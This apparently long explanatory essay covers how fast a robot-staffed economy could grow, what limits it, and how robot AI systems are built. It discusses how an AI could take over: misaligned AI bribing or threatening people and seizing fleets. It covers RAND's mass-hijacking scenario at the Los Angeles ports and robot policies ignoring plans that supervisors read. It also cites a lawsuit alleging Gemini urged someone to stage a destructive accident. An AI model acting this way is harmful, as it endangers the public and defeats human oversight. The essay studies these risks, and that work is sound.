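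For the real tables, Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year. Today's economy grows by only a few per cent a year, with people consuming about four-fifths of what it produces and most investment only replacing things that wear out. Once robots can staff new factories, nearly all of the output could go into expansion.

The estimate assumes that AI can do all the necessary work, that there is no other new technology, and that a mass-produced humanoid costs $30,000. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a reason to think such a price is possible. If every doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar energy, a thousandfold increase in production would bring the cost of a $100,000 robot down to about $11,000.

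The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. Its growth rates give these doubling times in years:

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
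| Also some output going to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A doubling about every year is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. People who wanted to enjoy some of the new wealth would slow growth to a doubling every two or three years, which would still be very fast.

In Binder's model, making robots takes up only 1.4% of output, compared with nearly 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. Even if robots and the computing they need both cost ten times as much, output at today's operating hours would still double in 2.1 years. This result also bears on durability, since a robot that wears out several times faster is much like one that costs several times more. Growth would stop only if robots were far less durable than Binder assumes, or if they were bad at looking after all the other machines.

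### Materials, construction and chips

Running out of metal would not slow this economy much, because mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that miners would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and that costlier minerals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust oil reserves. An economy that ran entirely on nuclear power would double in about 1.4 years, and one that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5. Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is too favourable.

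Construction time matters more, especially when the economy is growing fast. In the robot example, if six months pass between doing the labour and having a working robot, the doubling time rises from 0.87 to about 1.2 years. A two-year delay raises it to 2.1 years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if cost were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. AI could speed up the planning, and robots could work through the night, but concrete would still need time to set.

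The world also has to build the first robot factories with the machinery it has now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of all output went into investment and new capacity took six months to come into use, energy production in the model would double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. The model starts after full automation becomes possible, so these figures don't include the time it takes to develop AGI.

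Wartime production suggests that the early stages could move this quickly. According to Denain and Rivière, US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold a year before it. That is much faster than the precedents behind Lee's forecast. But the government redirected whole industries to achieve this growth, and the aircraft factories could hire people. Denain and Rivière exclude robots that build robots from their estimates because they expect the effect to matter only once many capable robots are at work.

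Computer chips may be harder to scale than robots. An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the US argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that even AGI with working humanoids would raise the growth of advanced chip production only from 14% a year to between 17 and 18% over the next two to three years. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for each one. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through a factory. Engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail, because thousands of manufacturing steps affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands. An AI would therefore need some knowledge that nobody has, in addition to the knowledge in workers' heads that Lee describes.

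When a reader raised a similar objection, Binder replied that chips would make up only a small share of the equipment in a robot economy, and that builders could make up for long waits by starting more factories at once, though he said he had not investigated the question in detail. The engineer looks only two or three years ahead and Binder's transition takes longer than that, so their estimates conflict less than they seem to. But Binder's answer depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. He assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If the true figure were a thousand times his, each worker would need about eight servers, and the supply of chips could limit growth until AI became more efficient. This seems to be the most serious gap in the case for fast growth.

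### Regulation and the last tasks

Governments could forbid or slow all of this. Binder thinks regulation would delay growth but not prevent it, because a country that allowed robots would become far richer than one that banned them, and some country would allow them. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks together would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She points out that the industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business and already tries to automate its own research.

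This is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power stations, which usually need permits and often face local opposition. Binder assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delay completely in one of his faster estimates, in which older production methods and cheaper machines cut the doubling time to four to eight months. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables measure what machines could produce and don't cover what governments and voters would permit.

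Binder also answers the argument that people will still have to do the last part of each job. If robots could do 19 tasks out of 20, he says, workers could concentrate on the remaining one, so production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of people. This works if workers can move to where the remaining tasks are, so it works less well for widely scattered jobs like the ones Lee lists. Still, a twentyfold expansion would leave plenty of time and money to automate many of those tasks.

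### Why fast growth raises the risk of a takeover

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AI systems with goals opposed to ours would have to become self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and survive, because they would soon shut down if they still needed people to run power stations. They might take control earlier, while still relying on people for physical work. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and she worries about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then need to bribe or threaten only a few.

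Competition gives people a reason to build the robots themselves. Luisa Rodriguez describes a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, in which companies or governments convert car factories to make robots. Superintelligent AI in a data centre controls the robots as they weld and assemble. Whoever does this first gains huge economic and military advantages, so rivals feel pressure to do the same. Kokotajlo expects this path to end in an AI takeover by default.

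Yearly doubling makes that pressure much stronger. A country that started two years before an otherwise equal rival would have four times the rival's production. Forethought's researchers suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough to dominate it militarily. They also consider whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A government that feared this would find it hard to wait for proof that its AI systems were safe. It would also have little time to change course. If robots could do 1% of the necessary physical work and their number doubled every year, they could do all of it in less than seven years.

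Growth of this kind would make it harder for people to resist an AI that tried to seize control. Today, such an AI would depend on workers who could refuse to repair its power supply. An AI would try this only if a separate failure gave it goals that its developers did not intend and did not notice or could not correct. Binder is also concerned about the people who would own the robots. Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them, and he warns that a state with robot factories and a robot army might no longer need citizens for either role.

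## The view that robots already connected are the main risk

An attack on people might need only robots that somebody else had already bought, whereas an AI that had to survive without people would need mines, chip factories and power stations. On this view, the danger depends on how many capable robots software can reach, and could arrive long before robots build other robots. The attacker could be a government, a criminal group or an AI with goals that its developers did not intend. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, see the immediate risk in machines already on sale, such as four-legged robots and driving assistants, since armies don't yet use fully autonomous robots widely in combat.

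### How capability could spread by update

Most intelligent robots run their AI on board, using a model adapted to that type of robot. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, points out that this makes progress slow but also deliberate, because somebody has to choose to do the engineering. He thinks robot-use agents could change that, and his argument has five steps:

1. A language model can use a robot as a tool, much as it already uses web search or a whole computer.
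2. The model runs in the cloud and is not tuned to any one robot, so the same model could operate a car or a factory arm.
3. The robot therefore needs no new sensors, motors or chips. It only has to send out its sensor data and accept commands.
4. A software update can arrange this, even on machines that people bought for other purposes.
5. After that, a better model in the cloud improves every connected robot at once.

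Isola accepts that dedicated systems still control robots far better than language models do, but he argues that new capabilities can spread quickly. A company that had sold a million robot lawnmowers could, in principle, connect them all to a language model overnight without shipping any parts. He expects benefits as well as risks, and he mentions hacking only in a footnote. The alarming version of his argument also requires that somebody could and would use those robots to cause harm.

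An experiment at King Abdullah University in Saudi Arabia supports the idea that one model can run very different machines. In *RACAS*, Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026) connected the same system to a wheeled robot, an underwater vehicle and a newly designed robotic limb that could not have been in the language model's training data. For each robot, they wrote a description, a list of permitted actions and a task, without changing any code. The system completed every task, and the model calls cost less than $100 in total. But the tasks only involved finding an object or moving up to it, and each action took five to ten seconds. The real wheeled robot needed about 26 actions when seven would have been enough, so it took two to four minutes to cross part of a room.

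### RAND's worst case

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) start by noting that the world already has millions of robots, counting driverless cars, drones and household machines, far more than the US government has soldiers and civilian staff. A hijacked robot is like a disloyal employee because it is already inside the home, port or factory. If many robots shared a flaw, one attacker could reach all of them.

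Proponents of this view worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. Mobility gets the robot to a target, and hands let it do many different things there. Onboard computing lets it keep operating without a connection. They argue that a single update or hack could make millions of such robots serve an enemy, which they call a systemic vulnerability.

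In Vermeer and colleagues' main example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads and railways so that help can't get through. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had replaced many of the people who knew how to do them. They don't explain where the explosives would come from, which would probably be the hardest part to hide. They think states, organised groups or an AGI with harmful goals of its own could do catastrophic damage, and that even a lone attacker could cause mass casualties.

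They qualify the argument heavily. They expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practice for computer-controlled machinery could reduce those risks if people applied it properly. They note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. Most of today's robots lack the dangerous combination, and they point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The total of millions is therefore a poor measure of the worst case. Cars and drones are the main exception, since they can do great damage without hands.

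Vermeer and colleagues would have designers build safety in from the start, then add security, and then use liability, standards and a few bans. Their options include these:

| RAND's option | What it would do | A likely cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of robot controllers | Leave control to narrow AI built for the task | Gives up much of the value of a general-purpose robot |
| Allow updates only by wire, at authorised chargers | Prevent hijacking through a wireless update | A tampered update still reaches every robot that charges |
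| Accept wireless commands only from authorised sources | Shut out strangers | Whoever seizes the authorised source controls the fleet |
| Limit speed, reach and turning force | Reduce the harm any one robot can do | Rules out some fast or heavy work |
| Require wireless shutdown and keep-away signals | Steer a faulty robot away from people and critical sites | Attackers may jam or fake the signals |
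| Fit only the parts a job needs | Leave a hijacker less to work with | Buyers need several specialised machines |

Vermeer and colleagues say most, if not all, restrictions would have an economic cost, because the same abilities make a robot useful and dangerous. They would therefore fit the rules to the setting. A vacuum cleaner needs little regulation in an office but should not be allowed in a military command centre. They would ban weaponised general-purpose robots with AGI from all civilian use. Even then, inspectors would struggle to check so many machines, and a manufacturer could meet the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Perlo and colleagues find that current rules in the US, the EU and the UK are poorly suited to robots that act autonomously and keep learning.

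### Rollback and shutdown

Software developers can usually test a program in isolation, undo its changes and switch it off. Several researchers now argue that robots make all of this harder. In *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who founded the Physical AI Safety Institute, argue that an AI aiming at physical harm today usually has to persuade a person to help, and that a capable robot would remove that obstacle. Their example comes from a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told someone to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck. The person waited, but the truck never came, so they went home. A robot would have had no truck to destroy either, so the example illustrates an AI's intention to cause harm better than the difference a robot would make. Häon and Stocking accept that persuading people is still the easier route for AI.

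The argument about undoing damage is stronger, because a developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but nobody can undo an injury like a crushed hand. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* adds that a developer can often test software on an exact copy of the data it will handle, while a robot's simulator only estimates the real world. A robot's log also records what the robot perceived, which may not be what happened. Stopping can be dangerous too, since a drone falls if it stops its rotors and a robot that freezes may be holding something hot. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that older industrial safety standards avoided many of these problems because engineers could map a robot's path and fence it off.

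Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab called Convergent Robotics, warn that shutting down a whole fleet of robots may require physical visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes. Returning the robots to an earlier version of their software could require the same. A permanent network connection would make both faster, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* describes a single robot's failure as usually local, such as one injury or one crash. But robots that share a model can all make the same mistake at once, so the risk grows with the number of robots running it.

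Robots are also easier to stop in some ways than software, which can copy itself to another server in minutes. A robot has one visible body and a battery that runs down. Alt and colleagues reply that a dexterous robot might remove its own safety hardware or build more robots. Removing safety hardware may take only a screwdriver and good hands, but building robots would require much of the robot economy that, on this view, the risk does not depend on.

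### Whether access is enough

A hijacker still has to make the robot do something useful. Berman and colleagues found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly and did much better when they sent commands to a ready-made controller. Walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, so the hijacker wouldn't have to work out how to make the robot walk. A better controller from the manufacturer also lets a hijacker do more with the robot.

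But the controller also enforces its maker's restrictions. A driverless car's software might accept a hijacker's command to drive to a junction and stop there, but it would still brake for pedestrians. To make the car hit someone, the attacker would have to deceive that software or replace it. A language model would make a poor replacement because it responds too slowly. The models that Berman and colleagues tested usually took 5 to 15 seconds to reply when given camera images, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 to 210 metres in that time. A fast, specialised driving program could do better, though the attacker would have to adapt it to the car. Drones may offer less protection, because many flight controllers simply fly the drone to whatever location they are given. Even so, the strongest model in Anthropic's *Project Pilot* could follow a person with a drone but flew it into a wall it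 mistook for a doorway.

Some attacks need very little skill. Vermeer and colleagues give the example of disabling cars to cause traffic jams, which an ordinary hacker could do without a language model. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions even without an attacker. AI would help attackers most by finding security flaws quickly and coordinating many kinds of machine at once.

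### Whether owners would grant access

Ashley and colleagues say most robots in use have an interface that lets other software command them, though they give no count. That interface may be on a factory's internal network and unreachable from the internet. A manager with a reliable welding robot has little reason to let a slower, less predictable AI model control it.

Household robots are more exposed because the manufacturer usually controls the updates. One company can decide for every robot it has sold, and owners may consent just by tapping "agree". Businesses may also become less cautious. Anthropic recalls that people at first manually approved nearly every action by AI coding agents, then within months trusted them to do long tasks with little supervision. It expects similar pressure in robotics once models match skilled teams, because businesses will start to see human oversight as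 a cost.

Owners' reluctance may slow the legitimate spread of robot-use agents, but attackers do not need the owner's permission, so only good security protects against theft. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that AI agents have already broken into computer systems without human supervision. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a new database shows that attackers can exploit most known robot weaknesses without touching the machine, although the practical risk to most British households is small today.

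### Whether a seized fleet would last

Isola and RAND have different machines in mind, and the difference matters most once people fight back. A robot operated from the cloud loses its operator if someone blocks the connection or the AI company suspends the account. An attacker could run an openly available model on other servers, but the commands would still have to cross a network. A robot with a capable model on board could keep operating without a connection, but it needs a powerful computer, which no update can supply. Cloud-operated robots, which could gain new abilities fastest, are therefore also the easiest to cut off. This weakens the claim that an update could turn today's robots into RAND's worst case, though less so for driverless cars and other machines that already carry powerful computers.

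Cutting mains power would stop a factory arm at once, but not a robot running on its battery. It would also disrupt hospitals and phone networks, so a government would probably try blocking the robots' connections first. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker seized 10,000 humanoids with two hours of charge each, and 500 crews could each disable four an hour. The crews would stop 4,000 robots before the other 6,000 ran out of charge. If the robots could recharge, the crews would need five hours to stop them all. People nearby would help, but more in some places than others. A family can often switch off or shut away one robot, while a warehouse at night may have hundreds of robots and only a few staff.

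Two hours is long enough for an attack like the one on the ports, and the worst outcome in RAND's analysis is mass hijacking before the authorities regain control. Lasting control is much harder, because an AI that seized today's robots would begin to lose them within hours as batteries ran down, parts broke and people intervened. To keep them, it would need people willing to charge and repair them, or other robots that could.

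## How language models and learned motion policies divide the work

Isola expects one better model in the cloud to improve every connected robot at once. That can happen only if the language model supplies much of the robot's skill. If the motion policy supplies most of it, somebody has to train a better policy and install it on each type of robot. Researchers disagree about how to divide the intelligence between the two, and the systems they have built since 2022 divide it very differently.

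### Choosing from a list of skills

In 2022 a language model could describe how to clean up a spill, but it had no information about the room or what a particular robot could do. Google researchers addressed this with SayCan, introduced that year in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They gave a robot a fixed list of trained skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The language model estimated the probability that each skill was a sensible next step. A second network, called a value function, estimated from the robot's camera image how likely the skill was to succeed. SayCan multiplied the two estimates, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest result.

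Suppose someone reports a spill and no sponge is in view. The language model scores "pick up the sponge" at 0.6, but the chance of success is only 0.2, so the product is 0.12. It scores "find a sponge" at 0.3, with a 0.9 chance of success. That product is higher, at 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once one is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8. If the language model still scores that action at 0.6, the product rises to 0.48 and the robot reaches for the sponge.

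Engineers can read both scores, so they can trace a bad choice to its cause. A robot that keeps grasping at a missing sponge has a faulty value function, while one that fetches a hammer has a faulty language score. But SayCan can't do anything that is not on its list of skills. It also estimates success before a skill starts, so it responds poorly when a skill with a high score fails.

### Writing the control program

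Another Google project, *Code as Policies* (2023), had the language model write a program in place of choosing from a list. Engineers supply functions for finding objects and moving the arm, and the model combines them. For "put the plate on the stove unless there is a pan on it", the program might be:

```
plate, stove, pan = find("plate"), find("stove"), find("pan")
if distance(pan, stove) > 0.30:
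    pick(plate)
    place(plate, above(stove, 0.02))
```

Because programs can contain conditions, loops and arithmetic, a few functions cover many requests that nobody planned for. "Move the plate a little to the left" means subtracting a few centimetres from one coordinate. A person can read the program before it runs, try it in a simulator and change a line.

The program can handle objects only as well as its functions allow. If `pick` crushes paper cups, the model can call it at a different moment or aim at a different part of the cup, but it can't make the grip gentler unless the function has a force setting. Some skills, such as folding a shirt that lands differently every time, are very hard to write as rules. Researchers teach VLAs such skills by training them on recorded demonstrations.

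### Inside a vision-language-action model

Google introduced the term vision-language-action model (VLA) in 2023 with RT-2. It started with a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it to output robot actions as if they were words. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models: A Life-Cycle Survey*, review 89 works on VLAs and related models. A VLA still usually starts from a vision-language model, because that model already links the word "plate" to pictures of plates.

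To put the plate on the stove, the VLA first cuts each camera image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of the instruction, and usually the robot's joint angles, into lists of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then combines information across these lists, so that the numbers for "plate" depend on the squares that show the plate. The last part of the model converts the result into movement.

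RT-2 controlled a robot by dividing the range of each motor value into bins and outputting one bin at a time. At seven values per command and 50 commands a second, one second of movement takes 350 outputs. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues found that this approach typically performs poorly on dexterous skills recorded at high rates. A hand barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so a model can score well in training by repeating the previous value. Their alternative, FAST, compresses the movement data before the model trains on it, using the same mathematics as JPEG compression.

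Most recent vision-language-action models for handling objects predict an action chunk, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as a short sequence of actions predicted in one call to the policy. NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1, for example, produces 16 actions in 64 milliseconds. At 120 actions a second, those 16 actions last 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one runs out. Chunks also reduce accumulated error. Each prediction starts from wherever the last one left the hand, so making fewer predictions gives the hand fewer chances to drift. But chunks also make the robot slower to react. If a plate slips just after a one-second chunk begins, the policy may not respond for most of that second.

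Computing the next chunk of commands while the robot moves avoids pauses, but the new chunk may begin with a different motion and make the arm jerk. A method called real-time chunking prevents this. If the model needs 80 milliseconds and the robot executes 50 commands a second, four more commands from the old chunk will run before the new one is ready. The model keeps those four fixed and generates the rest to follow smoothly from them. According to Kadam and Parsa, this works on many existing policies without retraining.

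### Flow matching

People who demonstrate a task don't all do it the same way. If half of them move the plate to the left of a cup and half to the right, a policy that learns the average will move it straight into the cup. Flow matching avoids this by training a network to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. In training, the computer takes a recorded action a, draws a random number n and mixes them:

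x = (1 − t) · n + t · a

Here t runs from 0, where x is all noise, to 1, where x is the recorded action. The network receives x, t and the encoded images and instruction, and outputs a velocity v, which is how x should change. Training adjusts the network to reduce

error = (v − (a − n))²

The difference a − n is the straight path from the noise n to the recorded action a. If the recorded action is a 3 cm move forward and the noise is −1, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the correct velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4.

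When the robot is working, there is no recorded action, so the network starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps, often about ten. If a value starts at −1 and its velocity is a constant 4, each of ten steps adds 0.4 and the last reaches 3. A chunk of 16 commands with seven values each contains 112 numbers, and the network adjusts them all together, which helps keep the movement smooth. Some starting noise leads to the path left of the cup and some to the path on the right, but little leads to the middle.

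Averaging does less harm when the demonstrations are similar. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, predicts actions directly, without noise. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the retraining raised average success from 76.5% to 97.1% and made action generation 26 times faster. Kadam and Parsa consider direct prediction well suited to narrow tasks and describe flow matching as the current default in leading systems.

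A flow-matching network also needs information from the vision-language model. In *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) connect the two at every layer, so the motion network can use the same internal data that the vision-language model uses to relate words to parts of the image. In their tests this worked better than passing along each layer's output. During joint training, early errors from an untrained motion network can damage what the larger vision-language model learned from the web. One remedy, knowledge insulation, stops those errors from changing the larger model.

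### A slow model guiding a fast one

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes a two-speed design like that of Figure's Helix. A vision-language module interprets the scene and the instruction ten times a second, and another module generates the movements. The developers trained the two modules together, so the signal between them is learned. It is a list of numbers that a person can't read as a plan or easily edit.

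The large, slow model can run somewhere other than the robot. Google's Gemini Robotics runs its vision-language model in the cloud and a smaller network on the robot, and together they take about a quarter of a second to respond to a new image. Because each response contains a series of commands, the robot can still receive 50 commands a second. AsyncVLA, a navigation system, tolerates delays of up to six seconds between a large model on a workstation and a small network on the robot. It reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials among pedestrians.

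These systems show that a slow model in the cloud can direct a moving machine if the machine also runs a fast onboard policy suited to it. A software update that only sends camera images to the cloud would not provide that policy.

RAND's worst case would need the whole model to run on board the robot. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison of the main models, every full model whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or in the cloud. The small computers designed for robots ran only the lighter half of a split system.

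### Which parts of a hierarchy matter

A hierarchical system keeps the planner and the policy as separate models and connects them with something a person can read, usually a short instruction. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a comparison of such systems, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*. They used a simulated two-armed robot and changed one part of the system at a time. Five tasks were short, five needed several skills in a row, and five had indirect instructions, such as putting "the object you pour coffee in" on a plate. Each task had 200 trials of up to two minutes.

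They then compared three complete systems. The first gave the whole instruction directly to the policy. The second, a simple hierarchy, added a planner that did not reason before answering and issued new instructions on a fixed timer. The third, the best hierarchy, combined the strongest version of each part.

| Test | Policy alone | Simple hierarchy | Best hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
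| Tasks with several skills | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Fruits placed correctly by a real robot | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

A planner helped most on long tasks and added nothing on short ones unless the researchers also improved how it worked with the policy. The best simulated system had an unfair advantage because the simulator gave it exact data on which objects were touching, while the real robot had to work that out from camera images. The real robot still placed 12 of 15 fruits on plates of the matching colour and recovered from one misplacement, but five trials is a small sample.

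Letting the planner reason before answering helped with every model tested, but making the planner bigger hardly helped. When the researchers repeated this check in another simulator with open models from Alibaba, planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded in 76%, 71% and 73% of trials. Larger policies did perform better, apparently because they followed instructions better.

Extra training can weaken a policy's ability to follow varied instructions. When the researchers trained Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 further on a single instruction, the success rate of the planner and policy working together fell from 73% to 32%. The policy had become less responsive to any other wording, so the planner had much less control over it. A company that tunes a policy to perfect one job could therefore make the robot harder to direct.

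The planner also has to decide when to issue the next instruction. Checking whether the last step had succeeded worked best, even when the check was sometimes wrong. Asking the planner to predict how long each step would take worked worst, because the policy takes a different amount of time on each attempt. With a fixed timer, an interval of four to eight seconds was a good compromise between leaving the policy with outdated instructions and calling the planner too often. Giving the planner a record of the current attempt barely helped, but a summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task did help, probably because it showed which instructions the policy could carry out.

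These results count against the strongest version of Isola's argument. If a planner eight times larger adds little, upgrading the model in the cloud may also add little until the policies on the robots improve. But the tests required only easy planning, and the researchers suggest that bigger models might matter more for unfamiliar problems, such as operating a new coffee machine. Their Gemini 2.5 planners date from 2025, and far stronger models now exist. The tests also used scenes where nothing moved on its own and ignored delay. Counting delay would have favoured smaller, faster planners.

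A perfect policy would need no planner, since it could carry out the original request by itself. The DeepMind researchers think policies are more likely to become very reliable at short commands but still need a planner's help with long tasks.

### When the policy ignores the plan

A readable plan is useful only if the robot follows it. In September 2026, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested whether a robot does so in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*. They adapted π0.5 so that a planner produced up to seven waypoints, each with a target position, a gripper setting and a duration. A flow-matching network then generated the movement between waypoints. For the test, they replaced each target position with the robot's current position, which in effect made the plan an instruction to keep the arm where it was.

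On LIBERO's long tasks, the robot succeeded in 91% of 500 trials with the real plan and 91% with the plan erased. Erasing the target changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did. Swapping the camera image changed it 2.81 times as much as new noise did, and swapping the instruction changed it 1.58 times as much.

The policy learned to rely little on the waypoint because it also received the images and the instruction, which were enough to work out what to do in a familiar scene. Nothing in training rewarded it for using the waypoint too. The planner therefore used a lot of time and computation with almost no effect on where the arm went, although the policy did respond somewhat to the planned durations.

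Simply feeding the target into every layer of the network made performance worse. The target is almost the sum of the movements the network is learning to predict, so the network could do well in training without using the camera images. It then followed the target too closely, responded much less to the camera, and succeeded in only 15% of trials. The researchers fixed this by adding random errors to the target during training, leaving it out 15% of the time, and using the new connection only in the early, rough stage of flow matching. The success rate rose to 96.2%, and erasing the target now lowered that rate by 7.4 percentage points.

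They also made the planner faster by having it generate a whole waypoint at once instead of one number at a time. On a real two-armed robot, planning time fell from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds, and the arms, which had been idle most of the time, now moved 66% of the time. The real robot succeeded in 51 of 60 trials with both changes and 48 of 60 with neither, a difference too small to mean much. They trained each version only once, and they studied only one design, so other hierarchies may not have the same problem.

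The finding matters most to anyone who wants to supervise a robot by reading its plans. A person or a safety program could approve a harmless plan while the policy did something else. Editing a bad plan might fail to stop the robot for the same reason. The policies in the DeepMind study were less able to ignore the planner because they received only its instruction, not the original request. Even so, π0.5 stopped responding properly to new instructions after narrow training. A simple precaution before deployment is to change the plan and check that the robot's behaviour changes with it.

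### The case for one large model

In *Rho-1* (2026), Reka proposes using a single network instead of handing work from one model to another. Its 19-billion-parameter model handles text, images, video and robot actions. The company argues that each handoff adds delay and that a specialist model receives only a narrow request, not the full context. For example, a planner might tell a policy to pick up a glass without mentioning that somebody had earlier said it was cracked.

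Amazon's FAR-1, announced in December 2026, is larger still, with 62 billion parameters according to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026). About a billion encode images and another billion produce them. The remaining 60 billion form a transformer divided into many "experts", only some of which run at a time, so the model is much faster than its size suggests.

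FAR-1 represents text, images, distances and the outlines of objects with the same kind of tokens, the small units that language models read and write. It recognises objects, estimates distance and tracks movement, tasks for which a robot's developers might otherwise combine three separate programs. It can also predict future images of a scene. Amazon argues that separate programs are harder to integrate and can use more computing. By Amazon's own measurements, FAR-1 scores 58.1 at outlining objects named in words, against 54.1 for Meta's specialised SAM 3. Amazon also reports that FAR-1 rivals general models such as GPT-6 Astra at understanding images.

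FAR-1 is impressively fast for such a large model and can produce 34 tokens within 200 milliseconds of receiving a new camera image. If each motor value took one token, that would be enough for fewer than five commands for a seven-value arm, and just one for a humanoid with 29 joints. Compression like FAST's would fit more commands into the same number of tokens. Amazon describes FAR-1 as a base for building navigation and manipulation systems, and its score for outlining objects does not measure how often a robot finishes a job. The evidence for using one model for all perception is therefore stronger than the evidence for having that model also control every movement.

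Putting everything in one network does not guarantee that its parts work together, either. In the Nanyang experiment, the planner and policy were parts of a single model, but the policy still did not use the plan. Separate tools also have an advantage over a single model, because a simple program can compare their outputs and stop the arm if a distance sensor and an object detector give different positions for the plate.

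Companies that train motion models also disagree about how large the models should be. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training data, while models with 6 or 7 billion did better. Generalist AI concludes that dexterity takes more computation than abstract reasoning. If so, the 80-million-parameter motion policy in Figure's original Helix may have been too small to learn from very large robot datasets.

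But larger models are not always better for controlling robots. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) argues that the leading reasoning models plan well but are too slow and too large for practical robot control. The company's own model has 7 billion parameters and started as a generator of images, video and audio. It is a world-action model, which predicts both what the cameras will see next and what the robot should do. At its release it had the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a robotics benchmark, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and up to four times the speed. What it learned from video may have mattered more to this result than its size.

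### What each design gains and loses

| Design | Speed | Generality | Can people inspect it? | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored list of skills | Fast skills, with a pause between them | Only the listed skills | Yes, both scores are readable | Change the list or retrain one skill |
| Generated program | A pause to write it, then fast | Whatever the supplied functions allow | Yes, before it runs | Edit a line |
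| Single VLA | From 1–3 actions a second in RT-2 to 50 in newer models | Many objects, but weak on long tasks | Little, unless it also outputs its reasoning | Collect demonstrations and retrain |
| Slow and fast modules | 120 actions a second in GR00T N1 | Similar to a single VLA | Little, since the signal between modules is not in words | Retrain, often both modules |
| Planner and separate policy | New instructions every few seconds, with fast movement between them | Better at long and indirect tasks | Yes, if the policy follows the plan | Reword the instruction or replace the planner |
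| One large multimodal model | About five short outputs a second in FAR-1 | The widest range of inputs and outputs | Partly, through predicted images and distances | Retrain, with possible effects on every function |

Developers can make a VLA easier to inspect by having it output its reasoning before it moves, which can also improve its performance. In one experiment, training OpenVLA to write out its plan and the positions of objects raised its success rate by 28 percentage points. But generating this reasoning delays the robot's movement. Fang and colleagues note that such models may have to generate hundreds of tokens, or whole predicted images, before a single action. Their model, MolmoAct2-Think, estimates distances across the scene but updates only the parts that have changed, so re-examining a mostly still kitchen takes little computation.

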